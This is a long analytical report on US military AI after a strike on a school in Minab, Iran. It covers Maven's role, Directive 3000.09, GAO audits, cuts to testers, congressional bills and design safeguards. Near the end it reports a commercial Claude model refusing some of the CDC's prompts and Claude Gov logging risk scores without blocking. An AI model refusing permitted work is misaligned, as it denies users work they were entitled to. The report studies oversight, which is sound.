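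The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) is the most detailed reconstruction. It found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many weapons hit the school. It also gives the only count based on names, which comes from the London research group Airwars. Early American coverage, such as Michigan Public (2026), gave a slightly higher total. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the figure from a UN inquiry. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* gives one of several figures from Iranian state media.

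| Who gave the figure | Deaths at the school | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 175 | Washington Post, 11 March |
| US public radio | At least 165 | Michigan Public, 12 March |
| Airwars | 157 identified, of whom 123 were children; at most 168 in all | Associated Press, 2 July |
| Iranian state media | 168 in all | Associated Press, 2 July |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen, July or later |
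| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 | YAC News, 18 September |

The Airwars count is the best documented. It includes 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Airwars could identify 123 children, so the figure of 168 children probably comes from someone repeating the total as the number of children.

### People, data or AI?

In the first official explanation, on 11 March, US officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably ordinary human error in war and was unlikely to have been caused by new technology. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists and study satellite photographs. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

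History makes this explanation plausible. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. Most of that harm occurred before systems like Maven existed. The Minab record was also wrong years before the war. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

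Accounts already differed in the spring. Klare wrote in May that AI's role was unclear, but he also described a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". If that is accurate, software may have presented an old mistake to planners again. Reports in June and July focused on the unconnected tool and the bypassed warnings.

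In September Bloomberg published an account from Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the unreleased inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A Failure of Intelligence and Technology"; Kalinin, 2026) relayed it on 21 September. The officials blamed mistaken intelligence, old images and too much trust in Maven. Some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to detect stale or contradictory intelligence by itself. The command's civilian-harm team, by then cut from ten people to one, had not checked the site.

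Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. This reply is compatible with the officials' account, because people's trust in Maven could have mattered even if Maven did not create the error. If analysts believed that the software would warn them about an old record, they would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an error of omission and also a failure of training, which should have covered what Maven did not check.

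Bloomberg's sources describe staff waiting for a warning that Maven was not built to give, while CNN's describe commanders who received warnings and ignored them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in software other than Maven, or if senior officers saw them and the analysts did not. Staff who never got a warning need better software or training, but neither would stop a commander who saw a warning and went ahead anyway.

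On 17 September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

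The mission found that the US acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*), but not that the Americans knew they were bombing a school. It also cites civil society groups that considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. Its account of events is therefore close to that of the American officials, who call the strike a mistake, but the two sides disagree over how much care the law required before firing. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

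The Pentagon's inquiry could settle several of these questions. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and in May the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 22 September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

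The public still doesn't know who approved the target, whether anyone vetted it, or whether Maven nominated or ranked it. Cohen's sources also said that the military had not begun the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. According to the sources, Central Command had let only a handful of officers see investigators' interviews with those involved. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran had no access to the interviews, which might have helped them avoid a similar mistake.

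### More AI to check the data

Central Command has nonetheless changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World, summarising another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

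These changes address a weakness. Software can compare thousands of entries with maps and recent images faster than any staff could by hand. Suppose 30 of 1,000 targets are based on outdated records, and a checking program flags 27 of them along with 5 per cent of the sound ones. Analysts then have about 76 flagged targets to examine, which takes 19 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 250 hours to review every target. But the program misses three targets with outdated records, and analysts who trust it will probably look at those less closely than before.

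Nobody has published figures like these for the new version of Maven. Central Command could obtain some by running the software on records of buildings that the command knows have changed use, including some that changed long ago and some that look much the same from above. The results would also show staff which changes the software tends to miss.

Even after the upgrade, Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to correct each flagged entry. Otherwise the wrong record stays there for the next user, as the Minab record did after 2019. If CNN's sources are right, a commander in a hurry can also bypass a flag. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could cause another such strike.

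### Which check would probably have stopped it?

The inquiry has not been published, so any answer has to be inferred from press accounts. The most promising safeguard is a rule that if a planned target's record has expired, an analyst must check the record against current images and public sources before anyone approves the target.

Such a check would very probably have found the school. Its walls, entrances and play area had been visible in satellite images for about nine years, and it appeared in business listings. The check also doesn't depend on the 2019 note. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database might have removed the school from the list years earlier, but only if someone had acted on the note, and it wouldn't help with outdated sites that no analyst had noticed.

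The new check might also fail, since people reviewed the building several times and kept it on the target list. What they looked at is not public, but a reviewer who asks whether a site is still a naval facility may settle for finding nothing that contradicts the label. The check would work better if the analyst saw recent images without the label and had to say what the building was used for.

The United States probably had enough time to follow such a rule. Thirty minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours, which 21 analysts could finish in three eight-hour days. The United States chose when to start this war and had been planning for one for decades. The rule would be much harder to follow for mobile launchers that might leave within minutes, but targeting those doesn't depend on years-old files.

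Striking at night might have saved the children even if nobody had noticed the mistake, because the school would presumably have been empty. But planners who thought the building was a military facility had no reason to consider pupils when choosing the hour, and they may have needed to strike when they did to achieve surprise or to hit many sites at once.

The rule would also have to bind senior commanders. Part of the safeguard already existed on 28 February, because alerts had flagged the old records, but officers bypassed the alerts. If those officers could also have waived the check, the strike would probably have gone ahead.

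## Do defence organisations follow their own rules?

The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts about old Iranian targets worked for the US Department of Defense, which has a directive on autonomous weapons, five ethical principles for AI, and a plan of 64 tasks for putting those principles into practice. By April 2026, about four years after adopting the plan, it had completed 35 of the tasks. In the meantime it had cut the staff who oversee weapons testing and protect civilians.

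### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy.

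A drone is semi-autonomous if its operator selects the target, which can be one tank or a "specific target group", such as a particular column of tanks the operator has seen on video. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a drone sent to destroy any T-72 it finds in a valley is autonomous.

The directive sets requirements for the services as well as for weapon design. Every weapon it covers must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, however the department buys it. The services must write doctrine for the weapon, train its operators and certify that they have done so. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's displays and switch its functions on and off. Testers must check that changes made after the first operational test have not weakened critical safety features.

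Weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the same rule can cover both a sniper's drone and a ship's missile defences, but it is also hard to break. A commander who sets the area and duration of automatic fire has exercised some judgement, and the directive doesn't establish whether that was enough.

Some autonomous weapons need a senior review as well. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and comes with a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. The reviewers then check that testing has taken place, that training and doctrine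 are adequate, and that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its data and surroundings. Applied to some familiar systems, the rules appear to work out like this:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is a senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Missile aimed at a target that a pilot has chosen | Yes | No |
| Patriot or Aegis firing automatically, under supervision, to defend a base or a crewed ship | Yes | No |
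| Device that jams enemy drones by itself without damaging them | Yes | No |
| Maven | Apparently not | No |
| The Army's network agents | No | No |

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons is understandable, since they protect people from attacks that leave little time to decide. But it would cover both Patriot and Aegis, the weapons used in the mistaken shootdowns since 1988. Both must still meet the ordinary testing and training requirements, and most of Patriot's problems were in those two areas.

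The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The department does not normally publish its reviews or waivers, so outsiders can't tell how often a weapon has failed the review or been exempted from it.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected against a realistic enemy, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will do so. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, calls this "a softer requirement" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

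No tester could keep the promise in the old wording. Even 299 flights without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of just under one in 100. The new wording reflects this limit better, but it is useful only if somebody decides how much confidence is sufficient. Otherwise an official in a hurry could accept 20 flights as enough. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help settle how safe a weapon must be. Because a weapon that never fired would be perfectly safe but useless, the directive also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

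Other changes in 2023 made the rules stricter. A weapon must now complete its attack within an intended area as well as an intended time. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, it needs a new senior review. Programme offices must record why a weapon doesn't need a review, which makes it harder to miss a weapon that does.

One change, however, widened the exemption for supervised defensive weapons. It used to apply only where people were next to the weapon and could shut it down by hand. It now also covers weapons that operators supervise over a network, including those on uncrewed ships. If the network link fails, nobody may be close enough to switch the weapon off.

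Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes. But it called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### Software that selects targets

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that points out possible targets to an operator is covered if it is part of a weapon, but apparently not if it runs in a separate system such as Maven. In that case, the directive's rules on testing and training apply to the missile but not to the software that proposed its target.

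CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that autonomous weapon systems should be defined by what makes the decision to attack. The term would then cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. Bondar and Mande, who wrote the analysis, want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, and they think command software will matter more in the next war than the drones it directs.

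Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who ran the aircraft-identification experiments, take the opposite view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. Both formerly worked on this policy area at the Pentagon. They distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets within it, and using a weapon against each target. Decision-support software belongs to the second stage, and people then decide whether to go ahead, so in their view the software is not a weapon system.

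That accurately describes who holds the authority. It is a less convincing reason to exclude the software from the rules, because a person with 72 seconds and no other source of information may add little to the software's proposal. But extending the directive to anything that contributes to a strike would also cover maps, supply tools and translation programs, and a handful of senior officials could not review them all. Targeting software could instead have its own requirements for testing, training and monitoring, without the three signatures.

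On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline, and the January 2023 version is the last known to be in force.

The definitions were a main point of dispute while that review was pending. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating them rather than starting again. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the revised policy would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego lists friendly fire as another of his concerns. He also asked whether the department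 had studied whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an American autonomous weapon, to turn allies against hosting US forces.

### Legal review, and the British and Australian rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons.

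Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. For an attack drone, the last question depends on whether the software can tell a tank from a bus, and the lawyers have to rely on testers' results to answer it. If the tests covered only clear weather, the legal review has the same gap, although it looks like a separate safeguard. Changing the software after the review makes the problem worse.

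A legal review also covers the weapon and its normal use, not each target. The missile that hit the school in Minab was apparently a Tomahawk, which would easily pass such a review. States have not settled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" and therefore needs a review.

Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI than Directive 3000.09. Its 2022 principles call for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording. In November 2024, a directive called JSP 936 set requirements for AI across all of defence, including decision-support software as well as weapons. It relies on senior officers in each part of the ministry who are responsible for the AI used there. In October 2025 they published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence,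 2025).

In a 2019 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described control as a chain that begins with law and design, continues through testing, certification, training and rules of engagement, and ends with an evaluation after the weapon's use. Under this approach, control does not depend entirely on any one official or signature. Australia's defence science organisation later published a method for ethical AI, as research rather than binding policy. The method includes a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a formal legal and ethical plan.

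As written, the British rules have the widest scope and the American directive requires the most specific approvals. It is much harder to say whether Britain or Australia follows its rules any better than the United States does. The British progress report is the ministry's account of its own work, whereas the American record looks poor partly because an outside auditor checks it and reports to Congress.

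### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The US defence department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". Its 2022 plan for this approach assigned 64 lines of effort to offices across the department. The chief digital and AI office provides guidance and policy, and the services and agencies carry out most of the work.

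According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the office's records listed 29 of the 64 lines as unfinished in April 2026. The department had completed 55 per cent in roughly four years, and at that pace it would need about three more years to finish the rest. This count gives every line equal weight, although appointing a responsible-AI lead in each service, which was among the first to be finished, was presumably easier than building tools to test a model.

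The division that runs the programme was authorised to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three by February 2026. By then the department knew of 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Three people can't supervise that many projects. They can write guidance and answer questions, as the plan expected, but even that is a lot of work for such a small team.

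The council in which the services discuss responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that the pause made it harder for the Joint Staff to coordinate tasks from the 2022 plan, and for the Air Force to learn from others while it built its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

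GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies in mid-2025, asking each about one use of AI. Nine had set up or begun setting up an oversight body in their guidance. The answers about the systems themselves were weaker:

- Four of the ten respondents reported that no requirement for their system matched the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Four had not identified the system's operational risks.
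- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment.

GAO's ten cases, out of at least 378, were not chosen to be representative, so they can't show how common these gaps are. They do show that an organisation can have an oversight body without knowing whether that body will monitor a particular system. Two of the reported problems are specific enough to fix. The Marine Corps could not get the responsible-AI tools on its classified networks, where much military work takes place. The Air Force found that companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

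The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had put the under secretary for research in charge of the whole AI office, so the office's chief no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

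Staffing was already a problem when GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. GAO later reported that the department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. Other buyers could have learned from the Air Force's difficulty with secretive vendors, for example.

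### Fewer testers and civilian-protection staff

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46. He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to soldiers faster. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

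Halving this office leaves fewer independent people who can reject a weak test plan or insist that a service act on a bad result. It does not halve the amount of testing, because the services' own test agencies run most operational tests. Patriot's history suggests that independent oversight matters, since operational tests revealed the system's misclassification problem before 2003 but the developers did not fully correct it.

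The department cut its civilian-protection staff from 40 people to nine. These staff study how strikes harm civilians and advise commanders on how to avoid that harm. The cuts included most of Central Command's team, which had not checked the site in Minab. Hegseth argues more broadly that the department had become preoccupied with restrictive rules and should prioritise lethality.

Spending on autonomous weapons is rising rapidly while these offices shrink. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys such weapons, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The department then requested about $54 billion for it, 240 times as much. Gallego (2026) asked whether the group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

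These cuts do not break Directive 3000.09, which lists the test office's duties but does not set its size. The department can therefore comply with the text of the directive while losing much of its ability to check whether a weapon meets the directive's requirements.

### The case for speed

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 starts from a "wartime footing". It calls for an "AI-first" force, sets new timelines, and measures AI by its effect on the mission. It states that moving too slowly is a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. It sets up a board to remove barriers and lets it waive requirements that are not in law. The strategy also asks for new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

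The strategy also changed the emphasis of "responsible AI", which, according to GAO's summary, now involves using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. The AI office must bring existing policies into line with the strategy's directives, so some of the 29 unfinished tasks may be changed or dropped instead of completed.

Delaying a weapon to test it can lead to deaths. Suppose a new gun for shooting down drones would save one soldier a month, and testing takes three months. One design in ten has a fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard, and testing finds the fault half the time. On average, testing saves 0.6 lives (0.1 × 0.5 × 12), but three soldiers die because of the delay. A one-week test that finds the fault only a quarter of the time saves 0.3 lives and loses about 0.23 to the delay, so it is better than either the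 three-month test or no test.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on the weapon. If the software picks fixed targets for a war whose starting date the United States can choose, a week's delay may do very little harm, while a single mistake can kill more than 150 people. The argument from urgency is stronger for defensive weapons, and for soldiers already under attack, than for planned strikes.

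Review can also turn into paperwork that takes time and protects nobody, as the repeated reviews of the Minab school's entry did. The department has had trouble with slow approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to speed up the department's historically lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. In Ukraine, Helsing improved its HF-1 drone by fielding it early and listening to the crews.

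There is less evidence for cutting the reviewers. Patriot's testers found the fault in time, but the follow-up failed. If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed alerts in Iran, at least one serious failure came from moving too fast. While the responsible-AI council was not meeting, the services also ran into problems that they told GAO working together would have helped with. The department's own 2022 plan described responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because soldiers use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it.

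Cutting staff does not necessarily make testing faster. If a test plan needs a week of an expert's attention and the office loses half its experts, plans either wait longer or get half the attention. A better way to save time would be to drop reviews that have found nothing in years and keep the people whose tests find faults.

### Guidance that never becomes a required document

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most decision-support software, so the ordinary rules for buying software matter more. The department's main route is the software acquisition pathway, created in 2020 to replace procedures better suited to ships and aircraft. A programme plans first, then releases software in short cycles with regular feedback from users.

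Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether this route works for AI. They traced two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning phase. At each point where a programme office had to write a document or make a decision, they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on what AI needs.

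The pathway handled frequent releases and cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, noticing when its performance drifts, or deciding when to retrain it. Guidance existed on some of these subjects and on human oversight, but in supplementary documents rather than those every programme has to produce. The study lists 20 documents that might apply to a software programme, and only a few at the end of the list deal specifically with AI.

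A targeting model, for example, may become less accurate in winter. Its programme office must write a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a product support plan. If none of these documents has to state how far accuracy may fall before the model returns to testing, careful offices will include a limit anyway, but busy ones will leave it out without breaking any rule. This may partly explain why three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system.

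Lugo and Davis examined documents as they stood in November 2025 and did not follow real programmes, so they can't show how often offices leave such things out. They propose two modest changes, an AI branch of the existing pathway and additions to documents that programmes already write. Adding a retraining threshold to a test strategy would take far less time than setting up a new review board.

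### What Congress may change

A defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without going through Congress. On 8 June 2026 two Democratic senators introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), which would put much of the directive into law, which only Congress can change. The bill would set a policy of using as much autonomy and AI as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

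| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons and Reed's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | The under secretary for research, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long it lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| AI other than weapons | Excluded | Partly included, but the wording is unclear |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review for urgent need | The under secretary can temporarily waive the updated legal review in a conflict or for a compelling national interest |

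The bill is looser than the directive in some respects. A weapon would need approval from one under secretary instead of three officials, and the policy office would no longer have a role in the decision. The bill's three-year limit is stricter, because a system would need a new review even if nobody had declared a change to it.

The bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, which suggests that it would cover Maven. But its exceptions include systems "that are not weapon systems", in the same words as the directive, so lawyers could argue that Maven is exempt. The bill also sorts systems into two levels of "human judgment", but these describe how much harm a failure would do. Neither level specifies what a person has to decide or how much time they must have.

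Another exception would allow weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify Congress. Any of its defence committees could object within 30 days. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of this text into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Liang adds that the draft sets out what human responsibility requires, including a way for operators to intervene and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could include events like the close calls that Patriot crews had in 1991. Reliable organisations record such events by habit, and the draft would make this a legal duty. Horowitz and Kahn object that the draft contains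 dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation" on a subject that many lawmakers misunderstand.

The draft would also make the operational test director "ensure" that covered systems work as expected against a realistic enemy. The department dropped the word "ensure" in 2023, and the director's office has half its former staff. Unless Congress also restores the office's staff and budget, the law would require more certainty than the testers could provide.

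The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it is clearer about software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls that a "big change".

Congress has already acted on a smaller scale. The defence act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Many promote faster adoption, but one requires a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating AI.

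The department is building new institutions without waiting for the next defence act, which Congress was still working on in early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a command that Hegseth proposed in the autumn. The Senate's draft of the act would create a similar command and make it responsible for doctrine and joint training.

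## How much can technical design do?

Congress can require that operators be able to stop a weapon, but engineers have to build the control that lets them. In 2003, the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby failed because it relied on an officer's memory. Engineers later built a Weapon Safe setting into the weapon, which relies much less on memory.

### The case for putting design first

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that people control a military AI system mainly when they design it. He thinks nobody can reliably correct a badly built system once it is in use. Operators in combat are tired and hurried, and they often have no more information than the machine and process it more slowly. He trusts last-minute overrides less as the stakes rise.

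Santoro gives the example of soldiers looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. They must judge each white van they see by its movements, its timing and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. He argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. Somebody must also decide how many harmless vans it is acceptable to hit to avoid missing one dangerous van. He wants commanders to settle that in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

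Suppose 1,000 white vans pass in a week and ten carry explosives. At a sensitive setting, the software flags nine of the ten, along with 5 per cent of the harmless vans, or about 50. At a strict setting, it flags six of the ten and 0.5 per cent of the harmless vans, or about five. The strict setting spares about 45 harmless vans but lets three more bombs through. Few soldiers could apply the same threshold consistently for a week, but software applies it to every van.

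The right setting can change, though. If the attacks die down until only one van in 1,000 carries explosives, the strict setting will still flag about five harmless vans a week. Roughly nine in ten flagged vans will then be harmless, compared with fewer than half before. The software won't detect the decline in attacks, so an intelligence officer has to notice it and a commander has to change the setting.

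Santoro anticipates the objection that combat is too varied for any model. He sees no reason why an operator under extreme pressure would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data. But a situation that is new to the model can be familiar to the operator. Snow on a vehicle may confuse a classifier trained on few images of snow but hardly bother a soldier. Santoro's claim also excludes operators who have information the system lacks, such as the officer in USS Gettysburg's strike group who in 2024 saw friendly markings on a track that others had called a missile.

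He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in what it attacks. This suits software that proposes hundreds of targets a day, because a change in its errors could show within a week. It would work poorly for Patriot, whose crews fire so rarely that three airmen had been killed before the crews' mistakes formed a pattern.

Santoro offers no test results, and much of what he calls design consists of organisational decisions. Engineers can write a threshold into software, but its value has to come from doctrine.

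### What the main measures prevent and cost

| Measure | Error it prevents | Cost | Whom it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of area and time | Attacks in places or at times the commander never considered | Real targets outside the limits escape | Whoever sets the limits |
| Required confirmation | Launches that nobody intended | Seconds, which may be too many | An operator able to recognise a mistake |
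| Visible modes | Orders that do something other than what the officer meant | Room and attention on a crowded display | A crew that looks |
| Points at which an operator can intervene | Mistakes that someone notices after an engagement has begun | Delay, and often a data link that an enemy can jam | Someone watching |
| Displays of uncertainty | Treating the software's guess as a fact | Reviewers' time | Testers who check the scores |
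| Dates on target records | Strikes based on old files | Analysts' hours | Analysts who look again, and commanders who wait |
| Linked databases | Corrections that never reach planners | Mistakes spread as easily as corrections | Someone who settles conflicts between records |
| Limits enforced while an agent runs | Actions beyond the agent's authority | Legitimate actions blocked | Whoever writes the rules and grants exceptions |

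Simple limits on where a weapon can strike can achieve a lot. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for half an hour could strike anywhere within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If software confines it to a radius of five kilometres, the area shrinks to a hundredth of that, and the commander has a far better chance of knowing who is inside. But the limit works only while the drone can determine its position, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation.

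Confirmation protects people only if the operator has time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. The group cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven. But it also says the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as it says Patriot engagements did in 2003. If that is right, five seconds is too short. The proposal would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which probably include Patriot.

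The Army has made human confirmation depend on the type of target. According to Brookings, its later manual let Patriot crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. That rule alone would probably not have saved either jet in 2003, because it relies on the computer's classification, and both times the computer had misidentified the jet as a missile.

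A headquarters display showing each battery's mode might have prevented the second of those shootdowns. Adding more warnings to a display is less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing a driver-assistance feature. Tesla issued a software update with more prominent alerts, but it provided no training with the update, and drivers could ignore some of the safety features. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

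Designers can also give people more time to intervene by accepting more risk to the machine. Brookings cites a proposal by Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, that an uncrewed system should move closer and look again instead of firing quickly in self-defence. Some machines would be lost, but no one would be aboard. A Patriot crew can't accept that risk as readily because the soldiers are next to their equipment.

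Displays of uncertainty work if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 labels marked 90 per cent certain are right. Outside its training conditions, a model may give high scores to wrong labels. If reviewers examine only labels that score below 80 per cent, then in familiar terrain they will miss about ten errors in every 100 labels marked 90 per cent certain. In new terrain, where perhaps 60 of those 100 labels are right, they will miss about 40 errors, even though the displayed scores are the same.

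A target record should show when someone last examined the site and which images they used. The date of the last approval is not enough, because staff revalidated the outdated Minab record several times. Regular checks need not take many staff. If 10,000 records each expired after a year and took 30 minutes to renew, renewing them would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three analysts working full time.

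Designers of linked databases have to choose what happens when two records disagree. If a building is labeled "naval base" in one record and "school" in another, the software could show both, let the newer record replace the older, or suspend the target until an analyst decides. Suspension is safest for the people in the building, but a careless user or an intruder could then take thousands of real targets off the list.

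Limits on a running AI system involve a similar choice between blocking and recording. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Claude, the Anthropic language model that analysts use through Maven. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Blocking has a drawback, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when the commercial version refused some of its prompts. Recording can prevent harm only if somebody in government reads the scores and acts on them.

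### Airbus, Boeing and the choice of override

Most of these limits can be hard, meaning nobody can exceed them, or soft, meaning a person gets a warning but can go ahead anyway. Airbus prefers hard limits and Boeing soft ones. Both have good safety records, but Kahn and colleagues also examine accidents in which the crew's knowledge did not match the aircraft's design.

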